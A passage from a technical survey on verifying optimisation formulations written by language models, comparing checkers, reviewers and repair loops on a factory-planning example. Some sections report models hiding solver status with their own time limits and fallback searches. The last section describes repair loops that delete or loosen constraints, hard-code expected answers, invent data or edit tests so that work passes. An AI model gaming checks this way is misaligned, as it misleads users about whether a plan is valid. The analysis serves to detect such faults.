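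*CP-SynC* sends a formulation back to the language model if the solver finds it infeasible or runs out of time. The prompt tells the language model to assume that the data are valid and not to drop required constraints just because the formulation seems too restrictive. These instructions are reasonable for the paper's benchmark, where every problem has a solution, but a real problem may have none, for example if a customer's order is impossible to meet.

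If the solver reaches a time limit, it may return a plan without proving that the plan is optimal. Suppose it returns (0, 8), worth 720 dollars, after proving that no plan can earn more than 800. This plan satisfies the formulation and earns at most 80 dollars less than the best plan.

The generated code can also hide the solver's status. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalize, Don't Optimize* that language models often added their own time limits to the code. Some also wrote programs that switched to a simple hand-written search when the solver failed, so the plan might not have come from the solver. The researchers had to forbid both in the prompt. A checker should therefore read the status directly from the solver, not from a message the generated program prints.

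### Recomputing the requirements and the profit

All the altered versions of the plant model return the status "optimal", so the checker can't tell them apart by status. It can learn more by calculating the inspection hours (x + y), machine-hours (2x + y) and profit (120x + 90y) for a plan (x, y), using only figures from the description. The table includes two more faults from the earlier list, an objective that omits the bracket profit and one that minimises.

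| Version | Plan | Inspection hours (8 available) | Machine-hours (10 available) | Profit reported | Profit recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection limit omitted | (0, 10) | **10** | 10 | 900 | 900 |
| Inspection limit reversed | (0, 10) | **10** | 10 | 900 | 900 |
| Machine-hours swapped | (8, 0) | 8 | **16** | 960 | 960 |
| Invented cap, y ≤ 6 | (2, 6) | 8 | 10 | 780 | 780 |
| Objective doubled | (2, 6) | 8 | 10 | **1,560** | 780 |
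| Bracket profit left out | (5, 0) | 5 | 10 | 600 | 600 |
| Minimises profit | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The checker rejects (0, 10) because the plan needs ten inspection hours and only eight are available. The manager learns that the plan is impossible and why, but not whether the formulation omitted the inspection limit or reversed it.

Recomputing the profit doesn't reveal that the formulation left out the profit on brackets. Brackets earn nothing in the formulation, so the solver's plan contains none and the recomputed total matches the reported one. Recomputing is more likely to reveal a missing cost. An activity whose cost was left out is free in the formulation, so the plan probably uses it, and the recomputed total then includes a cost that the reported one lacks.

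The checker must not reuse the formulation's constraints. If the formulation omits the inspection limit, a checker that reuses its constraints will accept (0, 10), just as the solver did. Gurobi's *Testing*, an undated guide to writing optimisation models with language models, suggests asking the language model to write code that checks whether the solution is feasible. If the user asks in the same conversation, the language model can easily copy its earlier constraints. The self-verification in *DCP-Bench-Open* has a similar weakness, because the language model sees its own formulation and output when it judges whether they are correct.

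CP-SynC's checkers are more independent because a language model writes them from the problem description and the input and output formats, without seeing any candidate formulation. Each checker is a short Python function that tests the solution against each requirement in turn and reports any violation, such as two queens sharing a column on a chessboard. The system generates three checkers and counts a solution as rejected if at least two reject it.

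These checkers can be wrong too. CP-SynC tested them on correct reference solutions, and single checkers rejected between 14.7% (when written by Claude Sonnet 4) and 26% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of them. The same language models raised false alarms much more often, at rates of 28% to 73%, when asked to read the correct formulations and look for faults. The experiment included only correct solutions, so it doesn't show how often either method catches real errors, and all five language models date from 2025 or earlier.

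Recomputation also works on plans that didn't come from a solver. Wang and colleagues asked language models to write complete search algorithms in plain Python. For a problem about packing squares into a larger square, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that put every square in the same corner when the instance was too large. The output had the right format, but a check for overlapping squares would have rejected it.

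### Plans that are allowed but not the best

An invented constraint can only remove plans. The description still allows any remaining plan the solver returns, so recomputing the requirements can't expose the fault. A missing constraint lets in forbidden plans, and the solver will return one if it is more profitable than every valid plan.

At the earlier test's profits of 60 dollars per housing and 90 per bracket, the invented cap costs the plant 60 dollars a shift. Yet the plan (2, 6) meets both limits, and its recomputed profit of 660 dollars is correct. It also uses every available hour, so it looks efficient.

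Any valid plan that earns more than the returned one would expose the fault, even if it isn't the best plan. Replacing one housing with a bracket gives (1, 7), which needs eight inspection hours and nine machine-hours and earns 690 dollars. The solver has proved that no plan in its formulation earns more than 660 dollars, so the formulation must exclude (1, 7) or undervalue it.

A simple heuristic could find this plan using only the checker's arithmetic, by making small changes to the solver's answer and keeping any that are valid and more profitable. With the original profits, it would also catch the two wrong objectives in the table. From (0, 0), making one bracket earns 90 dollars. From (5, 0), replacing one housing with two brackets raises the profit from 600 to 660 dollars.

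If the heuristic finds no better plan, that is only weak evidence that the formulation is correct, because the heuristic may not have searched far enough. If it does find a better plan, either the formulation or the checker that accepted the plan is wrong. For example, if the checker lacked the inspection limit, the heuristic would find (0, 10), and a faithful formulation would wrongly appear to be at fault.

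CP-SynC's benchmark scores solutions with an exhaustive version of this test. It adds a constraint to a trusted formulation, requiring the objective to be strictly better than the returned value, then runs the solver to check whether any solution exists. If none does, the returned solution is optimal. A plant manager has no trusted formulation and would have to rely on the heuristic.

### How often wrong plans break a rule

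How useful recomputation is depends on how many wrong answers break the problem's constraints and how many satisfy them but are worse than the best. Wang and colleagues measured this on 100 combinatorial problems, including scheduling, packing, routing and puzzles. For each problem, three language models wrote a program that passed a formulation to CP-SAT, a solver from Google. The researchers then ran the programs on 2,565 data sets that a reference formulation could solve within 256 seconds.

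One check classified each wrong answer by fixing its values in the reference formulation. If the reference then had no solution, the answer counted as infeasible. If the reference still had a solution but a better answer existed, the answer counted as suboptimal.

| Language model | Wrong answers | Infeasible | Suboptimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 469 | 83.8% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
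| GPT-5.3-Codex | 214 | 87.9% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 256 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At least 83.8% of each language model's wrong answers were infeasible, so an accurate checker could have caught most of them without solving the problem. In many cases the language model had missed one or two requirements in a long description.

Some of the infeasible answers may not have broken a real rule. The researchers examined the twelve problems with the most infeasible answers and attributed about 36% of the cases to a mismatch in output format. In a kidney exchange problem, for example, all three language models marked an unmatched patient-donor pair by pointing it to itself, which the reference didn't accept. But even without these cases, about 270 in all, roughly 85% of the remaining wrong answers are infeasible.

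A bigger reason for caution is that 58 of the 100 problems have no objective and ask only for an arrangement that follows the rules. If the program includes an invented constraint, its answer still counts as correct as long as some valid arrangement remains. If the constraint rules out every arrangement, the program returns no solution, and the table also excludes those cases. In a production problem like the plant's, where every plan has a profit, the same fault could produce a suboptimal answer.

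Other studies suggest that the mix of faults varies. Missing constraints were more common in Luo and colleagues' routing programs, but added restrictions were more common when *ORSMT* compared Qwen2.5's code with its formulas. Recomputation may therefore not catch five faults in six on a new type of problem.

### Describing the plan in words

A checker tests only the requirements its author thought of, but someone who looks at the plan may notice that it breaks a rule nobody wrote down. Gurobi recommends asking whether the objective value is plausible and drawing the solution as a chart, which takes no knowledge of optimisation. It also suggests trying a plan with every variable set to zero, trying the largest and smallest allowed values, and comparing a plan already in use with what the formulation calculates for it.

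The plausibility of a solution is only a rough guide to whether the model is correct. A manager used to earning 780 dollars a shift might welcome a forecast of 900 rather than question it. A plan of ten brackets and no housings looks extreme, but so does (0, 8), which is the best plan when the profits are 60 and 90. Optimal plans for linear programs often leave out many of the available activities.

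Opt-Verifier, the system from Liu and colleagues that also compares outlines of the problem, uses language models to check the returned solution. One call turns the solver's numbers into a description of what would happen if the solution were carried out. Another compares this description with the original problem, decides whether the solution is valid and comments on anything wrong.

In the reservoir example, where every canal ran full, the second call can detect that more water leaves some reservoirs than enters them. In the warehouse example, it flagged that the plan shipped 90 units from a closed warehouse and suggested that the link between shipments and the opening decision was missing.

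For problems too large to inspect, Opt-Verifier generates a small set of data, such as 10 warehouses and 20 customers, and examines the solution for that data. This can reveal a missing link between constraints, but not an error in the real data.

With GPT-4o-mini, removing the solution side lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 91.8% on NL4OPT, from 66.7% to 53.1% on Mamo ComplexLP and from 45.0% to 41.0% on IndustryOR. Removing the structure side instead lowered accuracy by about as much on Mamo ComplexLP and ComplexOR, but by much more on IndustryOR.

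Liu and colleagues also tested the two calls on errors that language models had made. The solution side caught 95% of errors in variables, 94% in objectives, 79% in constraints and 72% in parameters. The structure side had lower rates for variables, objectives and constraints, and has no figure for parameters.

However, these results don't measure inspection of the plan alone. The published prompt includes the formulation as well as the solution, so the language model could have found some of the errors by reading the constraints. The prompt also requires the language model to judge whether a better solution exists. This could in principle expose an invented constraint, but the language model has to do it without running a search.

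The false alarm rate is also unclear. A separate test used 300 formulations of IndustryOR problems, 270 of them faulty, so rejecting all 300 would have been right 90% of the time. Of the formulations that the solution side rejected, 86% to 93% were faulty, depending on difficulty.

### Smaller questions built by the solver

Judging a whole plan at once is hard when it has hundreds of variables. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to break the task into smaller questions, which a language model answers from the problem description. If those answers differ from what the formulation implies, the formulation gets a lower score.

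The first kind of question concerns constraints. VeriSimpl takes one constraint and has the solver find three plans: one that satisfies it with room to spare, one that meets it exactly, and one that violates it. All three satisfy the other constraints. The description should allow the first two and forbid the third.

For the plant's invented cap, the solver might return the plan (1, 7), which violates the cap. The formulation forbids this plan, but the description allows it because the plan needs only eight inspection hours and nine machine-hours. This mismatch exposes the cap even at the original profits, when the cap doesn't affect the best plan. If the other constraints already prevent a violation, as with storage for 10,000 items, the solver finds no such plan and VeriSimpl skips the question. Ample limits therefore don't cause the false alarms that they cause under ReLoop's five per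 cent rule.

To answer these questions, the language model writes a Python program that tests every plan against every requirement in the description. This is an independent checker like CP-SynC's, but it tests many plans instead of only the optimal one.

In the second kind of question, the language model receives the description and part of the optimal solution and has to work out the rest. For the doubled objective, it would see two housings and six brackets and calculate a profit of 780 dollars, while the formulation gives 1,560. In Abdul Rahman and colleagues' timber-trading example, a faulty formulation counted the storage cost several times for the same stock. Given the purchases, sales and stock, the language model counted it once per quarter and arrived at a different profit.

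Hiding a single decision is less informative, because the language model is still given the objective value and can calculate the hidden decision from it. With profits of 60 dollars per housing and 90 dollars per bracket, the capped formulation returns two housings and a total profit of 660 dollars. The number of brackets must then be (660 − 120) / 90 = 6, which matches the returned plan even though that plan isn't the best. VeriSimpl also includes one question with every variable hidden, and answering it amounts to solving the whole problem without a solver.

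VeriSimpl generates up to ten formulations and chooses the one with the highest combined score, breaking ties by checking variable types. If a formulation passes every question, VeriSimpl reports high confidence. In the table, precision is the share of these high-confidence answers that were right, and coverage is the share of right answers that received high confidence.

| Language model | Benchmark | Accuracy, direct prompting | Accuracy, VeriSimpl | Precision | Coverage |
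|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NL4OPT | 75.5% | 88.1% | 92.7% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | NLP4LP | 43.5% | 51.6% | 90.0% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | ComplexOR | 64.7% | 76.5% | 100.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | IndustryOR | 42.7% | 45.8% | 83.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | NL4OPT | 78.4% | 88.8% | 95.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | NLP4LP | 51.6% | 58.1% | 75.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ComplexOR | 64.7% | 76.5% | 66.7% | 15.3% |
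| DeepSeek-R1 | IndustryOR | 55.2% | 67.7% | 76.5% | 21.3% |

VeriSimpl raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 65.5% with GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 72.8% with DeepSeek-R1. Some of this gain may come from having several formulations to choose from and from correcting code that crashed. When the language model fixed its code after error messages, without any of VeriSimpl's questions, accuracy rose to 59.1% and 67.9%. Abdul Rahman and colleagues didn't compare their scoring with a plain majority vote among the same formulations.

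The confidence signal is useful with GPT-4o. On IndustryOR, fewer than half of the model's answers were right overall, but 83.3% of its high-confidence answers were. The signal added less with DeepSeek-R1, whose average precision was 78.5%. Outside NL4OPT, the percentages come from few cases. The 100% on ComplexOR works out to seven answers out of seven, and the 66.7% to two out of three.

Coverage is low, so most correct formulations fail at least one question. For GPT-4o, the main reason is probably the question that hides every variable, since coverage was 27.7% with that question alone and 78.9% with only the constraint questions. But precision was 75.7% with only the constraint questions, compared with 91.5% with the full set.

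### Faults that survive inspection

A formulation that lacks a constraint can still return the best plan, as the version without the inspection limit does at profits of 140 and 60. Every recomputed figure is then correct, and no heuristic will find a better plan. The omission appears only when profits change, so checking the returned solution can't replace tests on other data. VeriSimpl's constraint questions cover more than the optimal plan, but they still use one set of data.

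VeriSimpl also has no question about a requirement that the formulation omits entirely, as Abdul Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. A question about another constraint may expose the omission by chance. If the plant's formulation omits the inspection limit, the solver could choose (0, 9) as a plan that leaves a machine-hour free. The language model should reject this plan because it needs nine inspection hours, which is more than the description allows. If the solver chose (4, 1) instead, the plan would fit the description and the omission would go unnoticed.

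A failed recomputation proves a fault only if the checker's reading of the description is right, just as a failed test in Li and Hai's method proves one only if the assumptions behind it are right. If the checker repeats a misreading in the formulation, the plan passes. In the telecoms problem, a checker that also added up path lengths demand by demand would confirm GPT-5.6-Sol's value of 3,680.

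In one of VeriSimpl's failures, the formulation for a company that makes two dog foods subtracted the processing costs from revenue but not the cost of the grain and meat. The language model had to calculate the profit from the production quantities. In one run it included the cost of the raw materials, and the check failed, as it should have. In another run it left that cost out, as the formulation had, and the wrong answer passed.

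Writing the checker without access to the formulation, as CP-SynC does, prevents copying, but the checker and the formulation can still omit the same requirement. A person can catch some of these shared omissions if the checker prints its sums along with the verdict. For example, a plant manager can notice that the list includes machine-hours and profit but not inspection, without reading any code.

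## How the checks compare on the same faulty models

The table gives the expected result of five of the checks on each altered version of the plant, with the reason for it. These results come from reasoning about the plant, not from measurements of the published systems. They assume that back-translation compares the description and the formulation in both directions, and that the number roles behind Li and Hai's tests are correct. The known-answer test calculates the profit from the returned plan and ignores the solver's reported objective value.

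| Version | Back-translation | Known answer at profits of 60 and 90 | Five per cent rule | Li and Hai's tests | Recomputing the returned plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection limit omitted | Caught: no sentence about inspection | Caught: 900 instead of 720 | Caught: profit doesn't respond to the limit | Missed: they allow a constant profit | Caught: needs 10 inspection hours |
| Inspection limit reversed | Caught: "at least" instead of "at most" | Caught: 900 instead of 720 | Caught: profit doesn't respond to the limit | Caught: extra hours make it infeasible | Caught: needs 10 inspection hours |
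| Machine-hours swapped | Caught: hours attached to the wrong products | Caught: 540 instead of 720 | Missed: every limit still matters | Caught: 960 where 450 is required | Caught: needs 16 machine-hours |
| Invented cap, y ≤ 6 | Caught: a sentence with no source | Caught: 660 instead of 720 | Missed: every limit still matters | Missed: profit never moves the wrong way | Missed: the plan is valid |
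| Objective doubled (harmless) | False alarm, unless the comparer allows rescaling | Passes: the returned plan earns 720 | Passes | Passes | Flagged: reports 1,560 but earns 780 |

Back-translation and the known answer catch all four silent errors, but the first requires a careful reader and the second requires well-chosen test data. The table leaves out voting, because its result depends on the other formulations, and exact comparison, because it needs a trusted formulation.

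### Direct review by a language model

The simplest check, direct review, is to give a language model the description and the formulation and ask whether they match. It needs no solver, test data or second formulation, so researchers often use it as the baseline for other checks. It can also consider everything at once, including units, variable types and requirements that the formulation omits. The table shows which faults the other checks can be expected to catch, but nobody can work this out in advance for direct review, so its reliability has to be measured.

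A reviewer's objection can also be wrong. In one of *ORSMT*'s examples, a formulation assigned five construction companies to five stores at a cost of 34, which an SMT solver proved to be the minimum. Opt-Verifier's language model rejected the solution and proposed an alternative. It gave the alternative's cost as 34, but the listed costs add up to 37.

*OptArgus* tests whether specialist reviewers do better than a single reviewer. A coordinating language model reads the description, the formulas and the code, then calls whichever of four specialists seem relevant. The specialists cover the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code, and each lists possible faults with the evidence for them. Fixed rules then merge duplicates, drop poorly supported findings and rank the rest. If nothing remains, the system reports no fault. The baseline is one call to the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2,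 with the same material and the same list of 83 kinds of fault.

The single reviewer found fault with 51.7% of 484 models that experts had certified as correct, while the specialists found fault with 14.7%. The specialists' advantage in detecting faults was much smaller. On 1,266 models with one inserted fault each, the specialists identified the right family of fault in their top finding 76.7% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the single reviewer. They identified the exact kind of fault 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.9%.

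Much of the improvement on correct models came from the final rules. Without them, the specialists wrongly flagged 36.4% of the correct models. The specialists' advantage over the single reviewer also depends on the language model. With Qwen3-Max-Preview, the false alarm rate was 39.7% for the single reviewer and 27.3% for the specialists.

*OptArgus* also covers 6,292 optimisation models that thirteen language models wrote and nobody deliberately altered. Experts judged 2,084 of them faulty. The specialists achieved an F1 score of 0.617 and the single reviewer 0.521. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. A check that flagged every model would score 0.498, barely below the single reviewer.

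### One panel for several checks

Li and Hai ran several checks on the same 60 faithful formulations and 132 mutants, twelve for each of eleven changes. The reviewers in the table are language models that received the problem and the formulation and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tests (Li and Hai) | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| Five per cent rule | 78.8% | 56.7% |
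| Reviewer: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Reviewer: Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-flash | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five | 93.2% | 11.7% |

A check that flagged formulations at random would have equal detection and false alarm rates, so the difference between the two rates is a better measure of a check than its detection rate alone. The difference is 22 percentage points for the five per cent rule, 34 for Qwen2.5-7B, 48 for the sound tests and about 82 for the five votes of DeepSeek-V4-flash. Letting that model reason at greater length didn't help, as it caught no more faulty formulations than the five votes did and had a false alarm rate of 30.0%.

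The panel favours the sound tests in two ways. All 60 faithful formulations had already passed them, so their false alarm rate here had to be zero, although they also flagged none of the full set of 326. Their detection rate here is close to the 44.5% they reached on all the mutants with a trusted formulation, not the 29.2% they reached without one.

Of the mutants, 24 have a doubled objective or an extra constraint that has no effect on the tested data. The sound tests flag neither change, and they shouldn't flag the doubling. Without those 24, the sound tests detect 58.3% of the mutants, and the detection rate for a single call to DeepSeek-V4-flash rises from 91.7% to 97.2%. The single call therefore flagged 16 of the 24, and those flags were counted as successes in the panel's results.

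Li and Hai recommend running the sound tests first and the language model reviewer second. If a formulation fails a sound test, the user receives a proof that identifies the number and the broken relation. If it passes, the language model reviews it, and any objection goes to a person as advice. This procedure caught 106 of the 108 remaining mutants. Of these, 62 were caught by both methods, 43 by the reviewer alone and one by the sound tests alone. The sound tests therefore added almost nothing to detection, but they separated the flags that come with a proof from those that someone still has to investigate.

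### Two published systems on thousands of models

*ORSMT* tested two other groups' checks on far more models, but against a different standard. It reproduced Opt-Verifier and recorded how often that reproduction and ReLoop flagged the 1,905 pairs of formulas and code that *ORSMT* had proved different and the 7,867 that it had proved equivalent.

| Check | Flagged where formulas and code differ | Flagged where they are equivalent |
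|---|---|---|
| ReLoop, running the code | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| ReLoop, changing the data | 86.4% of the 375 decided | At least 86% of those decided |
| Opt-Verifier, structure side | 86.9% | 58.2% |
| Opt-Verifier, solution side | 93.8% of the 1,741 decided | At least 89% |

The 9.5% and 0.4% figures are for ReLoop's execution check alone. Its test with changed data, which applies the five per cent rule, reached a decision on only 803 of the 18,204 outputs. It flagged 324 pairs that differed and 369 that were equivalent. At most 428 equivalent pairs can have received a decision, so the test flagged both groups at about the same rate and couldn't distinguish them.

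These figures measure agreement between the written model and the code, which neither ReLoop nor Opt-Verifier's structure side was designed to compare. The formulas and code in an "equivalent" pair can also both omit the same requirement from the text. A check would be right to flag such a pair, so the last column isn't strictly a false alarm rate.

The paper's other counts put a lower limit on the real false alarms. Of the 7,867 equivalent pairs, 4,588 also had the right optimal value. Even if Opt-Verifier correctly flagged all the other 3,279, its structure side also flagged at least 1,297 of the 4,588 (28%), and its solution side at least 3,722 (81%). A few of the 4,588 may have had faults that didn't affect the optimal value, but it is very unlikely that four in five did.

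### What a pass is worth

The probability that a formulation that passes a check is correct depends on the check's detection rate, its false alarm rate and how often the language model writes correct formulations.

Suppose a language model writes 100 formulations and 60 are correct. A check detects 80% of faults and has a false alarm rate of 5%. It passes 57 of the correct formulations and 8 of the 40 faulty ones. Of the 65 that pass, 57 are correct, or 88%. In general, if p is the share of correct formulations, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

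$$
P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)(1-d)} .
$$

The next table applies this formula, and the matching one for flags, to the rates from Li and Hai's panel for cases where 60% or 90% of the formulations are correct before the check.

| Check | Passing ones correct (60% to start) | Flagged ones faulty (60% to start) | Passing ones correct (90% to start) | Flagged ones faulty (90% to start) |
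|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | 74% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Five per cent rule | 75% | 48% | 95% | 13% |
| Reviewer: Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 52% | 97% | 15% |
| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-flash | 94% | 75% | 99% | 34% |
| Reviewer: DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five | 95% | 84% | 99% | 47% |

A pass from the sound tests is about as informative as a pass from the five per cent rule. The tests pass all the correct formulations but also about half of the faulty ones, while the rule stops more of the faulty ones but also rejects over half of the correct ones. As the language model that writes the formulations improves, those that pass are more likely to be correct, but flags become less reliable. When 90% of formulations are correct before checking, more than half of even the five-vote reviewer's flags are wrong.

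Rates measured on a panel may not hold in real use. Li and Hai also applied their checks to 5,769 formulations that Qwen2.5-7B had written for four benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 96.5% of the formulations with wrong optimal values, but also 35.6% of those with right ones, a much higher false alarm rate than on the panel. About 90% of the formulations it passed had the right value, compared with 34% of the full set.

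The sound tests did much worse here, where they had no trusted formulation and relied on number roles that a language model had extracted. Of the formulations that passed them, 35% had the right value, hardly more than before testing. The paper's counts imply that at most 31% of the formulations that passed the five per cent rule had the right value, so passing it was weak evidence against a formulation.

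These results also weaken the case for putting proofs first. About 71% of the sound tests' flags were on formulations with wrong values, compared with 84% of the reviewer's. A failed test still proves that the formulation contradicts the extracted roles, but the roles were often wrong. The more lenient version, which skips a test when the formulation contradicts the role, raised false alarms on 7.2% of the formulations with right values, compared with 16.1% for the standard version. The lenient version is a better choice for the first stage of triage, although it catches fewer faults.

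### Combining checks

If two checks each miss 20% of faults, the share that gets past both is 4% only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a fault that escapes one check is no more likely than any other fault to escape the second.

If the same 100 formulations must pass two such checks, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, the benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same faults. If the checks are independent, about 97% of the formulations that pass both are correct. If they miss exactly the same faults, the figure is 87%, slightly worse than the 88% for one check, because the second check catches no new faults but rejects some additional correct formulations.

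Real checks usually lie between these cases. Suppose both checks miss the same 15% of faults, perhaps because they rely on the same misreading of the text. Each also misses about 6% of the remaining faults, independently of the other, so each misses 20% overall. Together they miss 15.3%, nearly four times the 4% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. A third check that misses the same 15% could lower this to 15.0% at best.

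In Li and Hai's panel, the sound tests missed 45 of the 108 mutants and the five-vote reviewer missed three. If the two checks failed independently, we would expect about 1.25 mutants to escape both, and two did. This fits independence, but the reviewer's three misses are far too few to establish it. The panel also couldn't show a shared misreading of the text, because the sound tests took the roles from the benchmark's annotations, not from a language model's reading.

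Another check is therefore most useful when it uses information from outside the text, such as the plant's past production.

### Costs

The checks differ greatly in how much computation they need. Li and Hai's tests take about 25 solver runs on a typical word problem and took 102 on the bakery example, which has 22 numbers. Even 102 runs take much less computation than a call to a large language model. *ORSMT*'s exact queries took a median of 0.65 seconds per problem. The specialists in *OptArgus* need about 5.9 calls to a language model, 48,000 tokens and 57 seconds per formulation. Calling all four specialists every time raised the token count to 72,000 and didn't reduce false alarms.

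For an important decision, a person's time will usually cost more than any of this. Someone has to examine each flag, and a missed fault can lead to a plan that nobody can carry out. Li and Hai compare the two costs with a simple model, which assumes that the person correctly resolves every flag. A check is then worthwhile if one error costs more than

$$
\frac{\text{number of flags}}{\text{number of flags on faulty formulations}}
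$$

reviews. For their sound tests on the 5,769 formulations, this is 1,094 / 778, the figure of about 1.4 in their paper. The same calculation for the DeepSeek-V4-flash reviewer gives about 1.2, not counting the cost of the calls.

Both figures are low because two thirds of the formulations had wrong values, so most flags were correct. If the language model were right 95% of the time, a check with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would need about 2.2 reviews for each fault it finds. With the detection and false-alarm rates of the single DeepSeek-V4-flash reviewer from the panel, the number would be just over five. A company planning next month's production would probably accept that, but someone who runs hundreds of small what-if questions a day might not, and could use the reviewer only for plans that people will carry out.

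### Errors in the yardstick

All these rates depend on a standard for what counts as correct, and the standards contain errors. NL4OPT provides an annotated formulation and a numerical answer for its problems. Li and Hai solved the annotated formulations of 207 test problems twice, first allowing fractions and then requiring whole numbers. For 18 of the problems (9%), neither result matched the published answer. In one case the formulation gave 1,200 both times, while the published answer was 648. The formulation, the published answer or both must be wrong, but the comparison doesn't establish which.

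Of the 189 problems that did agree, 71 agreed only when every variable had to be a whole number. Most of the reviewers' false alarms on the panel were complaints that a formulation allowed fractions where the reviewer thought the problem required whole numbers. These complaints count as mistakes because the annotated formulations allow fractions. But in about a third of the problems, the published answer depends on whole numbers, so some of the complaints may have been justified.

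Optimal values are an even less reliable standard, because faulty models can have the right value. In the *OptArgus* study, experts found faults in 580 of the 4,788 models with the right value (12%). The share ranged from 1.0% for models written by MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for those written by ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, an older language model trained for this task. When a study scores reviewers against optimal values, as Li and Hai do for the 5,769 formulations, every correct flag on a faulty model with the right value counts as a false alarm.

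Inserted faults may also differ from those that language models make themselves. The two sets of faulty models in *OptArgus* show how large the difference can be.

| Family of fault | Share of inserted faults | Share of fault labels on unaltered output |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 21% | 4% |
| Variables | 28% | 46% |
| Constraints | 20% | 23% |
| Code | 30% | 27% |

Even the last column depends on which language models the researchers chose. More than half of the code faults in that column came from Qwen3-4b, the smallest of the thirteen models. The researchers left out stronger models, such as GPT-5.4, because those models made too few mistakes on these problems to study. The faults in a strong model's output may be harder to notice.

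The mix of faults can greatly change a check's detection rate. In *ORSMT*'s edits, comparing optimal values missed 13% of reversed constraints but 64% of the changes that let a whole-number variable take fractions. Li and Hai's panel includes no faults in variable types, although variables are the most common source of faults in the unaltered output. Their sound tests would normally miss a wrong variable type, since the relations they check hold for both fractions and whole numbers. On a panel with a more natural mix, the tests could therefore detect a smaller share of faults, while a reviewer that already tends to flag fractions might do better.

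Most of the models in these comparisons are also small. In *ORSMT*'s collection, a typical model has about three variables and three or four constraints, few enough for a reviewer to check one by one. None of the three studies measures how well a language model reviews a planning model with thousands of constraints.

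## Repair loops that make a formulation pass without making it correct

When a check flags a formulation, most systems have the language model revise it. The system sends the language model the error or the failed check, asks for a revision and checks again, until the formulation passes or the attempts run out. Such repair raises accuracy. But a pass after repair is usually weaker evidence of correctness than a pass on the first attempt, because the language model has revised the formulation to satisfy that particular check.

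*OR-LLM-Agent* (2025) describes a typical loop. If the generated code crashes, the language model receives the error message along with its earlier attempts and tries again, up to three times. If the code still crashes, or the solver finds no feasible solution, the language model rechecks the mathematical formulation and writes new code.

OptiMUS adds the code for one constraint at a time and runs the program after each addition, so an error message points to the newest constraint. The easiest way to clear the error is to delete that constraint. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues noted that a method can fix crashes by removing the relevant code, so they compared systems only on accuracy, not on how often the code ran.

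### From "infeasible" to "optimal"

Suppose the plant has a contract to deliver at least six items per shift, and the language model writes nine by mistake. The constraints are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
x + y &\le 8 && \text{(inspection)} \\
2x + y &\le 10 && \text{(machines)} \\
x + y &\ge 9 && \text{(contract)}
\end{aligned}
$$

and the solver reports that no plan satisfies them. Solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can also return an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that can't all hold together, although they can if any one of them is removed. Here the IIS consists of the inspection limit and the contract. The machine limit isn't part of it, because the plant has enough machine time for nine brackets.

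If the real problem has a solution, the correct constraints can all hold together, so at least one constraint in the IIS must be wrong. But the IIS doesn't identify which one. Each revision in the table makes the solver return the status "optimal".

| Revision | Plan (x, y) | Profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the contract to six items | (2, 6) | 780 | Faithful |
| Delete the contract | (2, 6) | 780 | Right today; with five machine-hours it would plan only five brackets |
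| Delete the inspection limit | (0, 10) | 900 | Needs 10 inspection hours; there are 8 |
| Raise the inspection limit to nine hours | (1, 8) | 840 | Needs 9 inspection hours; there are 8 |

Solvers can also repair such a model themselves. According to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025), they allow constraints to be violated at a penalty, which keeps the changes small. In the plant example, the smallest change is either one extra hour of inspection or one fewer item in the contract. Size gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and both leave the formulation wrong.

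If the contract really requires nine items, "infeasible" is the correct answer. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a loop that treats every infeasible result as a fault to repair. When the problem itself has no solution, the loop uses up its attempts and reports a failure that it could have diagnosed at once. It would be worse if the loop succeeded by changing the client's problem.

Some instructions come close to telling the language model to make a formulation pass without making it correct. An agent log in *Co-Evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) includes the prompt "rewrite the formulation logic to circumvent the identified strict infeasibility". A later step confirms that the new code differs fundamentally from the old code, but a large difference does not show that the new code is closer to the description.

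Loosening a constraint can still be the right repair. In a problem from *A²utoLPBench* (2026), several regions had a surplus and others a deficit. A language model first wrote the constraints as equalities. A second language model, acting as a critic, pointed out that the total surplus was 674 and the total deficit only 398, so the equalities couldn't all hold. The first model replaced them with inequalities and got the right answer. The critic had found a reason for the change in the data, and the solver's status alone would not have supplied one.

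An unbounded formulation is even easier to make pass. If the plant's formulation omits both limits, a revision could cap each product at 1,000 items. The solver then returns an optimal plan with a profit of 210,000 dollars. When ReLoop finds an unbounded formulation, it reports which variables can increase without limit so that the language model can correct their bounds. This helps when a bound is missing, but here two constraints are missing, and the new bounds hide that.

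A program can also pass by using the wrong data or hard-coding the answer. For example, it could pass the known-answer test with profits of 60 and 90 dollars by returning 720 whenever it receives those two numbers. Lian and colleagues saw language models invent data values during repair, so ReLoop blocks revisions that overwrite the data. If the language model can also edit the tests, it can change the expected answer. The same risk arises when an agent adapts tests to a new formulation.

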